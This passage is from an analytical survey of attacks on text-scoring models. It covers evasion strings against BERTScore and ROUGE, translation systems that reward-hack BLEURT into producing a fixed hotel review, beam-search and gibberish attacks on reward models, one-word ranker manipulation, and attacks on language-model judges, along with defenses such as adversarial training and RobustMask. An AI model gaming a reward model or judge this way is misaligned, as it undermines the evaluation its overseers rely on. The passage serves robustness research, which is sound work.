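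Chen and Eger describe an easier test by Karpinska and colleagues, which compared a translation with the same translation after adding an error. Recent metrics mostly got over 95% of these comparisons right. The test involves no paraphrases, so a metric passes if the error lowers its score at all. Together, this test and the harder one suggest that learned metrics lower their scores for most errors, but often by less than for a faithful paraphrase.

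The accuracy figures also depend on how hard the tester makes the choice. When Chen and Eger put both a wrong number and a negation in the same near-copy, accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher than with a wrong number alone. Their percentages are therefore good for comparing metrics, but they don't estimate how often a metric misjudges ordinary translations.

### Scoring by entailment

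An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability e that the second follows from the first. A good translation should say exactly what the reference says, so each should entail the other. For translation, Chen and Eger chose the score

½ [ e(reference → hypothesis) + e(hypothesis → reference) ].

Suppose the reference is "The minister met the ambassador and signed the treaty". With made-up probabilities, the score works like this:

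| Hypothesis | Reference entails hypothesis | Hypothesis entails reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed by the minister, who also met the ambassador | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| The minister met the ambassador | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| The minister met the ambassador and did not sign the treaty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both directions matter because a translation that leaves something out can still follow from the reference. The score also falls steeply when a single wrong word makes the statement false, a case that similarity metrics handle badly.

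Chen and Eger picked this formula from 15 options partly by looking at results on their own test data, which could have made it look better than it is. When they chose the formula for each dataset using only the other datasets, accuracy on the preference tests fell by just 0.7%.

Entailment metrics are weak in ordinary use. Their correlation with human ratings of individual translations was about 0.45, far below BLEURT's 0.71. They were also close to random guessing on spelling and grammar errors, which rarely affect whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and Eger suggest that the training data is part of the reason, since entailment datasets are full of simple sentences, such as descriptions of a girl playing a piano.

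A weighted average of the two kinds of metric does better than either alone in many cases. If N is the entailment score and M the other metric's score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

wN + (1 − w)M.

With w = 0.2, the accuracy of MoverScore, a metric related to BERTScore, rose from 48% to 66% on the preference tests, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.61. COMET and BLEURT also became more accurate on the preference tests, but COMET's correlation improved only slightly and BLEURT's got worse. So for metrics already trained on human ratings, like these two, the main benefit is protection against factual errors.

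Entailment metrics were more useful for summaries. When comparing summaries with references, the RoBERTa version passed 86.4% of the preference tests, versus 78.8% for the best standard metric and 18.2% for BLEU. On one of two summary collections, it also matched human rankings of summarization systems better than any standard metric did.

### Checklists of errors

A preference test shows only which text scored higher. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues also measured how far the score should have fallen. They wrote 34 editing rules, called templates, such as "add a negation" or "change the names". The templates cover six tasks, including translation, summarization, dialogue and image captions, and most target one quality, such as fluency or factual correctness. A few make harmless edits, such as changing "2 hours" to "two hours".

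Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each template damages a text, from 0 (no difference) to 10 (drastic change). Sai and colleagues then applied their formula from the previous section, which subtracts the change in the metric's score from the change in the human score. A negative result means the metric's score fell too little. Suppose a template turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday", and the average human penalty is 9 out of 10, so the human score falls from 1 to 0.1. If the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the result is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85.

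For translation, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore all gave scores that differed substantially from people's on negations, antonyms, and changed names and numbers. Dialogue metrics did not sufficiently penalize a system that answered "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" to everything. For generated questions, most metrics' scores barely changed when the question word was removed, as in "Was he born?" for "When was he born?"

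These metrics were among the best of the 25 in the study by the usual standard, correlation with human scores. A metric can correlate well with human scores and still fail on a missing "not", because ordinary outputs may contain few sentences with only that fault.

The size of the differences is less certain than their direction. The graduates rated the templates, not every edited sentence, so the same human penalty applies to mild and severe cases. The result also depends on how the metric's scores are rescaled. If a metric gives even nonsense 0.8 out of 1, its score can't fall by 0.9, and the formula will give a large error even if the metric ranks every text correctly.

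### Templates compared with automatic search

Automatic attacks on metrics and hand-written templates have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Hand-written templates | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only errors that the tester thought of | Any edit that the candidate sets and constraints allow |
| Cost | Writing the rules, then two scores per test | Many scores per text, then human checks of the successes |
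| Certainty about the right answer | Direction usually known, size needs human ratings | Direction and size both need human ratings |

The difference in certainty is large, since only about 9% of the automatic attacks that Leiter and colleagues checked preserved the meaning. Templates also produce errors, but less often. Chen and Eger found misplaced words such as "dollars billion" in about 1% of their number tests. A rule that replaces nouns at random will also occasionally pick a synonym.

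Templates tend to produce crude errors, however. Real translation systems seldom write "Melissa" for "Mali", and Chen and Eger expect metrics to have more trouble with subtler mistakes, such as a different name of the same type or a word translated in the wrong sense. A tester could find such cases by combining templates with a search. The candidate set would contain only wrong answers, such as a hundred other country names, and the search would find the one that the metric scores highest. Because every candidate is wrong, nobody would need to check that the edit should lower the score.

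The metrics in all these tests date from 2022 or earlier. BERTScore, BLEURT and the original COMET under-penalize wrong names, numbers and negations, but the tests don't show whether larger successors such as xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL do too. Kim and colleagues tested those two metrics but damaged only the references, so their results don't answer the question either. Preference tests could answer it without new human ratings.

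### Searching for text with a chosen score

A tester can also drop the original text as a constraint and ask what kind of text earns a given score. Leiter and colleagues call this an inverse metric. It takes a reference s and a target score t, and returns a hypothesis h that minimizes

|t − M(s, h)|,

where M is the metric. Their search starts from an existing hypothesis, replaces words at random with a masked language model's suggestions, and keeps the versions whose scores are closest to the target. It resembles BERT-Attack without any check on meaning.

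In their example, the reference is "My cat is old." and the starting hypothesis is "My cat lives since 17 years."

| Metric | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | My cat lives since 17 years. (start) | 0.253 |
| BLEU | My cat is on fire? | 0.398 |
| BLEU | My cat is at home. | 0.427 |
| BLEURT | My cat lives since 17 years. (start) | −0.514 |
| BLEURT | My cat lived for 17 years. | −0.594 |
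| BLEURT | My cat has aged ten years. | −0.111 |
| BLEURT | My cat dates back two generations. | 0.115 |

BLEU scored a sentence saying the cat was on fire above an ungrammatical sentence with roughly the right meaning, because "My cat is" matches the reference. BLEURT gave its highest score to a phrase that is close in meaning but that nobody would use about a cat. It also scored "lived for 17 years" below the ungrammatical original, which is defensible because "lived" suggests that the cat is dead.

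The search is weak. The targets for BLEU went up to 0.9, but the best result was 0.427, even though the reference itself would get the top score. The method can't change the number of tokens, so it can't produce many sentences. If it fails to find bad text with a high score, that is therefore not evidence that the metric is sound.

### Strings that score like summaries

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, looked for obviously bad text that would score as well as a good summary. With BERTScore's default settings, a single full stop scored about 0.892 on average against natural sentences, higher than any of the summarization systems in their comparison. This is probably because the underlying model's token vectors all point in fairly similar directions, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. Rescaling the scores would make them look more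 sensible, but the full stop would still rank first.

A full stop gets nothing from ROUGE, the standard summary metric, which counts shared words. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For sequences of n words, the score is

2 × (number shared) / (number in the summary + number in the reference).

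To exploit this, Mu and Lim trained a model to predict which words of an article would appear in its reference summary. Their program then copied the longest runs of such words from the article and joined them. The output began with a readable sentence, then broke down into fragments such as "three in the. the Ashes and he s."

Mu and Lim combined this with a second string to raise BERTScore as well. They used a genetic algorithm to find a sequence of symbols with a high BERTScore against one reference, then continued the search against the reference on which the sequence scored lowest. After about five rounds, the same symbols scored well against almost any sentence. They placed more than 512 tokens of these symbols in front of the fragments, which had no effect on ROUGE. Because BERT reads at most 512 tokens, the fragments did not affect BERTScore.

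| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and fragments | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |

ROUGE's result is more reasonable than it looks, because the fragments contain many of the article's important words and ROUGE was never designed to measure grammar. BERTScore's high score can't be justified this way, because it went to symbols that carry no information about the article.

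The attack is easy to block, for example by rejecting long runs of symbols. A grammar-correction program rated the combined string worse than the output of every real system. But a check that compared the grammatical structure of the output with that of the reference gave the string 0.168, almost the same as BART's 0.170 and better than the pointer-generator's 0.131. Mu and Lim expect that stricter checks would push attackers towards fluent sentences with false content. Preference tests show that metrics often penalize such errors too little.

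### Training a translation system to raise the score

Nobody has to set out to deceive a metric for such text to appear. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained translation systems in the usual way and then continued the training with a metric as the guide. For each source sentence, the system proposed 12 translations, and the metric scored them. Training then minimized the expected loss,

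Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y),

where P(ŷ | x) is the probability that the system gives to translation ŷ of source x, and Δ is a loss that is lower when the metric scores ŷ higher against the reference y. The system gradually shifts its probability to whatever the metric scores highly.

The table shows how scores changed for English-to-German systems by the time the guiding metric reached its peak. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

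| Guiding metric | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the system trained on BLEURT didn't translate the source but produced one of two almost identical German texts praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, including a word that doesn't exist. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation. A German-to-English system trained on BARTScore also produced a universal translation, which was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

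COMET's case is less clear because the 14.8% drop in BLEU could mean that the translations became worse or only that they were more freely worded. BLEURT's failure also depended on the target language. Scores on the other metrics fell sharply when the systems translated into German or Chinese, but stayed fairly steady when they translated into English.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the German training data, which would make such text easy for the system to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's training data has a similar bias. They attribute BARTScore's problem to its design, because a metric based on a model's probabilities gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate, such as repetition. Both explanations are plausible, but this evidence doesn't prove them. A direct test would be to remove the hotel reviews, retrain the system and the metric, and see whether the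 text still appears.

To fix this, Yan and colleagues added word-level constraints, either by keeping the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for predicting the reference word by word, or by combining several metrics. This made the guidance more robust and improved the translations. They also found that metrics built on the same language model tend to rise and fall together, so a developer who combines BLEURT with a second metric as a check has reason to pick one that isn't built on BERT.

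## Rankers, reward models and language-model judges

A preference test checks whether a metric scores a good text above a bad one. The same test suits many other models that score text, because they are mainly used to put texts in order. Search engines use rankers to sort passages by relevance to a query. Developers use reward models to score a language model's responses during training, and they prompt language models to act as judges that grade or compare texts.

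### Success by comparison

Tamber and colleagues apply this test to both rankers and reward models. Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to a text x, and let y be a better text than x. For a ranker, y is a passage that answers the query and x is an irrelevant one. For a reward model, y is the better of two responses to a prompt (the chosen response) and x is the worse one (the rejected response). The tester edits x into x′, and the attack succeeds when

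s(x′) > s(y).

As in the preference tests of metrics, the edit can change the meaning of x, and the tester doesn't need to set a threshold. The edit can even turn x into nonsense, because nonsense should also score below a good answer.

It assumes that x′, the edited rejected response, is still worse than y, the chosen response. Suppose a prompt asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the chosen response gives 1066 while the rejected one gives 1067. Changing 1067 to 1066 corrects the rejected response, so a reward model that then prefers it may be right. The assumption is safest when the rejected response starts out much worse than the chosen one and the attacker changes little.

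### Attacks on a retriever, a reranker and a reward model

Tamber and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The retriever, based on BERT, turns queries and passages into separate vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is fast enough to search 8.8 million passages. The reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, reorders a retriever's top 100 passages by processing each one together with the query. The reward model is a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

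In the search tasks, an attack succeeded only if the edited passage ranked first among all the passages considered. For the reward model, the researchers used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and attacked three rejected responses to each prompt. They left out prompts where any of the models already preferred a rejected response.

All the attacks used beam search. At each step, the search made 16 edited versions of each of its 16 best texts, scored all 256 and kept the best 16, which could include up to eight from the previous step. It stopped when the attack succeeded or after 512 steps. One attack could require up to 131,072 scores, whereas TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review.

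The researchers used three kinds of edit. Simple edits inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps used the HotFlip estimate, and masked-model swaps used suggestions from ModernBERT, a recent masked language model. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

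| Model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 31.2% |
| Reranker | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 21.1% |
| Reward model | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.3% |

Masked-model swaps need only the reward model's scores, yet they succeeded against it more often than gradient-guided swaps and took about half as many steps. Keeping a reward model's gradients secret would therefore give little protection against an attacker who can query it often enough to run this attack.

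Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues also tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained on 26 million pairs of responses. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 86.3% of responses against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why the number of steps is more informative

With a budget this large, almost every attack eventually succeeds, so it is hard to tell from success rates which model is more robust. Gradient-guided swaps always succeeded against every version of the retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained, but the average number of steps ranged from 15.8 to 24.3.

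A smaller budget spreads out the success rates but can make a defense look better than it is. The next table shows how well simple edits work against the ordinary retriever and one the researchers trained to resist them.

| Search | Most scores per attack | Ordinary retriever | Retriever trained against simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts, 8 versions of each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
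| 16 texts, 16 versions of each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The training mostly delayed successful attacks, raising the average number of steps from 62.7 to 263 in the larger search. The smaller search alone would suggest that it prevented nearly nine in ten of them.

The step count also has weaknesses. It depends on the initial gap between the scores of x and y, so an attack takes more steps against a model that scores good and bad texts far apart, even if each edit moves that model's score as much as it moves another's. A long search also changes more of the text, which makes it less certain that x′ is still worse than y.

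### When the edits improve the text

In some published examples, the swaps make an irrelevant passage partly relevant, so ranking it highly is a less clear error. For the query "is caffeine an narcotic", Tamber and colleagues started from a passage about trees and attacked its second half. After 113 masked-model swaps, that half described coffee cravings and loss of muscle, and the retriever ranked the passage first. The ranking was still wrong because the passage didn't answer the question, but the passage was no longer irrelevant. After 40 gradient-guided swaps, the second half was mostly nonsense, and the passage also ranked first, which was a clearer error.

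In an attack on the reward model, the rejected response gave instructions for a program that generates racial slurs, and the chosen response refused to help. Word swaps from a masked language model gave the rejected response a warning that producing racist content is illegal. The edited response was still worse than a refusal, but it was less harmful than the original.

No one rated the edited texts, so it is unclear how many of the successes were real errors. The high success rate of masked-model swaps is the most doubtful, because these swaps tend to produce readable text. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single masked-model swap may suit its context, in which case a small rise in the score need not be a mistake. Human raters could settle this by comparing each x′ with its y, which is easier than rating how much meaning an edit preserved.

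### Training a scoring model to resist edits

The comparison test also leads to a simple form of adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues made one small edit to each training text and added a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. They used it with simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. A further method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the token vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the result.

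Their combined training used all of these methods. For rankers, it also inserted the query into irrelevant passages and penalized the model if such a passage outscored a relevant one. The researchers left out training on paraphrases, which had helped little.

| Model | Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
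| Reranker | Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52.4) | 95.9% (82.5) | 0.2% |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

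For the reward model, combined training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%. With failures removed from the averages, successful attacks took about 141 steps, compared with 73 before the training.

Masked-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they needed 83.1 steps instead of 48.6. The success rate probably stayed high partly because none of the training used these swaps. If some of the swaps really do improve the response, training shouldn't eliminate all of the remaining successes.

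Robustness to swaps transferred poorly to inserted sentences. After the reranker was trained on gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences raised its scores 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than before. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated the weakness to insertions but made the reranker a little easier to attack with swaps. The reward model was a partial exception, because training it on inserted text also made swap attacks harder, raising the number of gradient-guided swaps needed from 93.8 to 142.

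After the combined training, the reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the reranker's average score on search benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

A larger amount of ordinary training data may help as much as adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model started from the same Llama model and had no known adversarial training. It withstood an average of 308 steps of gradient-guided swaps and 180 steps of masked-model swaps, both more than the reward model with combined training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the training data differed in quality as well as size.

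### Language models trained with the hardened reward model

A reward model also faces a kind of attack in normal use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it guides a language model's training, much as BLEURT guided the translation system that learned to write hotel reviews. Training then works like the search method in an attack, with the reward model as the victim. Reward hacking occurs when the search finds responses that score well without being better.

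Tamber and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size. Training included a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare the copies' responses to 1,774 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders.

| Strength of adversarial training | Drift penalty | Hardened reward model wins | Tie | Ordinary reward model wins |
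|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The hardened reward models led to better-rated responses in all four comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. The gains were small, at 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. By comparison, RLHF with the ordinary reward model improved on the original Llama model by 0.21 to 0.29 points.

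Copies trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the original. Tamber and colleagues interpret both results as signs of reduced reward hacking. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't count responses that exploited the reward model, and the judge was also a language model that may share some of the reward model's weaknesses. The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary benchmarks than the unhardened one, which could explain some of its benefit. But the high-strength one was barely more accurate and produced similar gains, so accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.

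### Nonsense that outscores good answers

If a response is gibberish, there is no doubt about whether editing improved it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to write responses, but a fixed rule replaced its tokens with other tokens before the reward model scored the text. Reinforcement learning favoured responses that scored highly after this replacement had turned them into gibberish. The attack used only the reward model's scores.

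They tried two rules for replacing tokens. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other took the token numbers from a Qwen model and looked them up in the reward model's own vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different tokens. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight jumbled responses with an answer from GPT-5.

| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
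|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained attack, Qwen token numbers | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The random-token control shows that the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any unfamiliar text, so the training must have found particular patterns that the model overrates. The successful responses consisted of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages.

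The experiment shows that a reward model can rank high on a benchmark of ordinary responses and still make very large errors on other text. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would produce responses like these. Ordinary training doesn't scramble the tokens, and it usually penalizes drift from the original model, a penalty that Zhang and colleagues removed. A fluency filter would probably also reject these responses.

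### Changing one word to move up the search results

Website owners have an obvious motive to attack rankers. PRADA, an attack by Wu and colleagues, promotes a document by replacing several of its words with near-synonyms. In *One Word is Enough* (2026), Karmakar, Saha and colleagues tested whether a single word could promote a document. They averaged the counter-fitted vectors of the query's words and chose the word whose vector was closest to that average. They then either replaced the most similar word in the document with the chosen word or inserted the chosen word into the document.

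The table shows results for 43 queries and two rankers, a BERT-based ranker and monoT5. The researchers gave both PRADA and the version of their own attack that tests 20 positions access to the rankers' gradients.

| Attack | Tokens changed, BERT | Success, BERT | Places gained, BERT | Success, monoT5 | Places gained, monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 12.3% | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% | 11.6 |
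| One word inserted, best of 20 positions | 1.5% | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% | 11.8 |
| One word inserted at the start | 1.0% | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| One word substituted | 0.8% | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% | 7.5 |

Success here means any rise in rank, which is much easier than reaching first place. Random edits would also raise some documents and lower others, so without a control it is hard to know how much of the 38.1% for substitution is due to the choice of word. Insertion at the best position clearly had an effect, but the inserted word came from the meaning of the query. Adding "caffeine" to a passage about coffee may make it slightly more relevant to a query about caffeine, and a small rise would then be correct. Karmakar and colleagues measured how similar the edited documents were to the originals, but not whether they had become more relevant.

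Many newer attacks add whole sentences. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a sentence for each document and kept the best sentence and position they found. This moved 62.2% of documents ranked between 51 and 100 into the top ten. Each sentence had to contain at least five key terms related to the query, so the same doubt about relevance applies.

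### A guarantee for search rankings

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing to rankers. It masks most of the words in a document at random instead of replacing them with synonyms, so its guarantee does not depend on a word list. It compares each masked copy with a competing document and takes a vote across the copies. An attacker's words can affect only the copies in which at least one of them is visible.

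A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose a passage has 20 words, each copy leaves four visible, and an attacker replaces two. The share of copies that show neither of the changed words is

C(18, 4) / C(20, 4) = 3,060 / 4,845 ≈ 63%.

These copies are identical before and after the attack, so no replacement can change more than 37% of the votes. If a better document originally won 90% of the comparisons, it still wins at least 53% and stays ahead.

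The method reduced PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7% and lowered ordinary search quality by 1% to 2%. Liu and colleagues report that it can certify more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of a document's content. The formal guarantee covers word replacements, so it doesn't directly cover attacks that insert words.

The guarantee is so broad that it blocks some real improvements as well as attacks. Someone who can replace 30% of an irrelevant passage may be able to make it answer the query, and the guarantee would still keep the passage out of the top ten.

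### Substitute words from a judge's own layers

An attack on a language-model judge can also take its replacement words from the judge itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers and predicts the next token from the output of the last layer. *Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) trains a small additional component that predicts tokens from earlier layers too. The attack replaces a token in the text with one of these early predictions. A second version also has the model rewrite everything after the replaced token, which makes the text more grammatical but can change its meaning.

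Dhole used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to produce the substitutes and to judge the quality of arguments. The judge had to pick the better argument in each of 75 pairs. With a few solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 0.42 on the original arguments to 0.34 on the edited ones. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.57.

These differences are within the range that chance could produce. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is

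√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.42 × 0.58/75) ≈ 0.057.

The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies on separate sets of examples would be about 0.079, nearly equal to the observed drop. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.07.

Dhole used the same arguments before and after editing, so a paired analysis would be more sensitive. It would count how many of the judge's answers became wrong after editing and how many became right. A drop of 0.08 is a net loss of about six pairs. If six answers became wrong and none became right, chance alone would produce a difference at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If nine became wrong and three became right, it would do so about 15% of the time. The paper reports only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

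Its other results also suggest a small effect. Dhole tried substitutes from six layers at six positions in the text. The 36 accuracies averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, with ten above 0.42. He suggests that some substitutes improved accuracy by making an argument clearer, but random variation explains the pattern equally well. A test on separate sets of examples would need about 570 examples per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.08.

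Even a reliable drop in rating would not prove that the judge had erred. Dhole notes that many substitutions damaged the grammar, and a damaged argument may deserve a lower rating. The 75 examples can show only that the method runs and that its effect on this judge is probably not very large.

### Absolute scores and pairwise choices

Larger studies provide strong evidence that people can manipulate judges, though mostly by means other than synonyms. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 papers on the security of judges. One of its main findings, from work by Raina and colleagues, is that judges are easier to manipulate when they give each text an absolute score than when they compare two texts. Raina and colleagues searched for short phrases that raise the score of any text. Comparisons are harder to attack this way because the same phrase has to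 work whether the attacked text comes first or second.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared 15 attacks on judges and also found that pairwise choices were more robust. They started from low-quality answers that people had checked. In the pairwise test, an attack succeeded if the judge failed to prefer a good reference answer. For absolute scores, they tried to allow for edits that really improve an answer. If s is the judge's score out of 10 and q is an automatic measure of quality from 0 to 1, they computed

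[s(x′) − s(x)]/10 − [q(x′) − q(x)]

and counted any positive result as a success. This resembles the formula of Sai and colleagues, with a program in place of the human raters.

The strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with absolute scores and 51.1% in pairwise choices on translation tasks. Part of this gap comes from the different definitions of success. For translations, q comes from BLEURT. An attack that leaves the judge's score unchanged but lowers BLEURT's from 0.50 to 0.45 gives a result of 0.05, which counts as a success. The success rate can therefore be high even when the formula's average result is small, as with GPT-5, where attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time on average and the average result was only 0.12.

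Comparing more than two answers also seemed to help. In tests on one judge, the attacked answer won less often when the judge chose among three candidates instead of two. Some of that drop would occur even if the judge chose at random, since the chance of picking a given answer falls from one half to one third.

The most effective attacks in this study inserted text aimed at the judging process. Attacks that searched the vocabulary for damaging tokens transferred poorly between models, and on average they did not inflate the scores of any of the four main judges after Li and colleagues adjusted for changes in quality. All the searches had fixed budgets, and Tamber and colleagues show how much a larger budget can matter. Token edits may therefore be more dangerous to a model that an attacker can query many thousands of times, such as a reward model in training, than to a judge that scores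 each text once.

The judge's prompt also affects how often attacks succeed. The same attack on the same 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.5% of the time with one standard prompt and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate to 14.2% by improving the prompt one part at a time. No type of model was consistently robust, and models built for reasoning had no clear advantage.

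Defenses reduced attack success but interfered with ordinary use. Splitting the text into different tokens before judging cut attack success on translations from about 60% to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal usefulness by the researchers' measure. Using another language model to detect attacks cut success to 27%, but the detector accepted only 67% of harmless inputs. In another study that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, attackers evaded individual defenses 32% to 67% of the time, while a committee of seven different models reduced attack success to 10% to 19%. A committee costs several times as much to run, so it is more practical for a final evaluation than for scoring every response during training.
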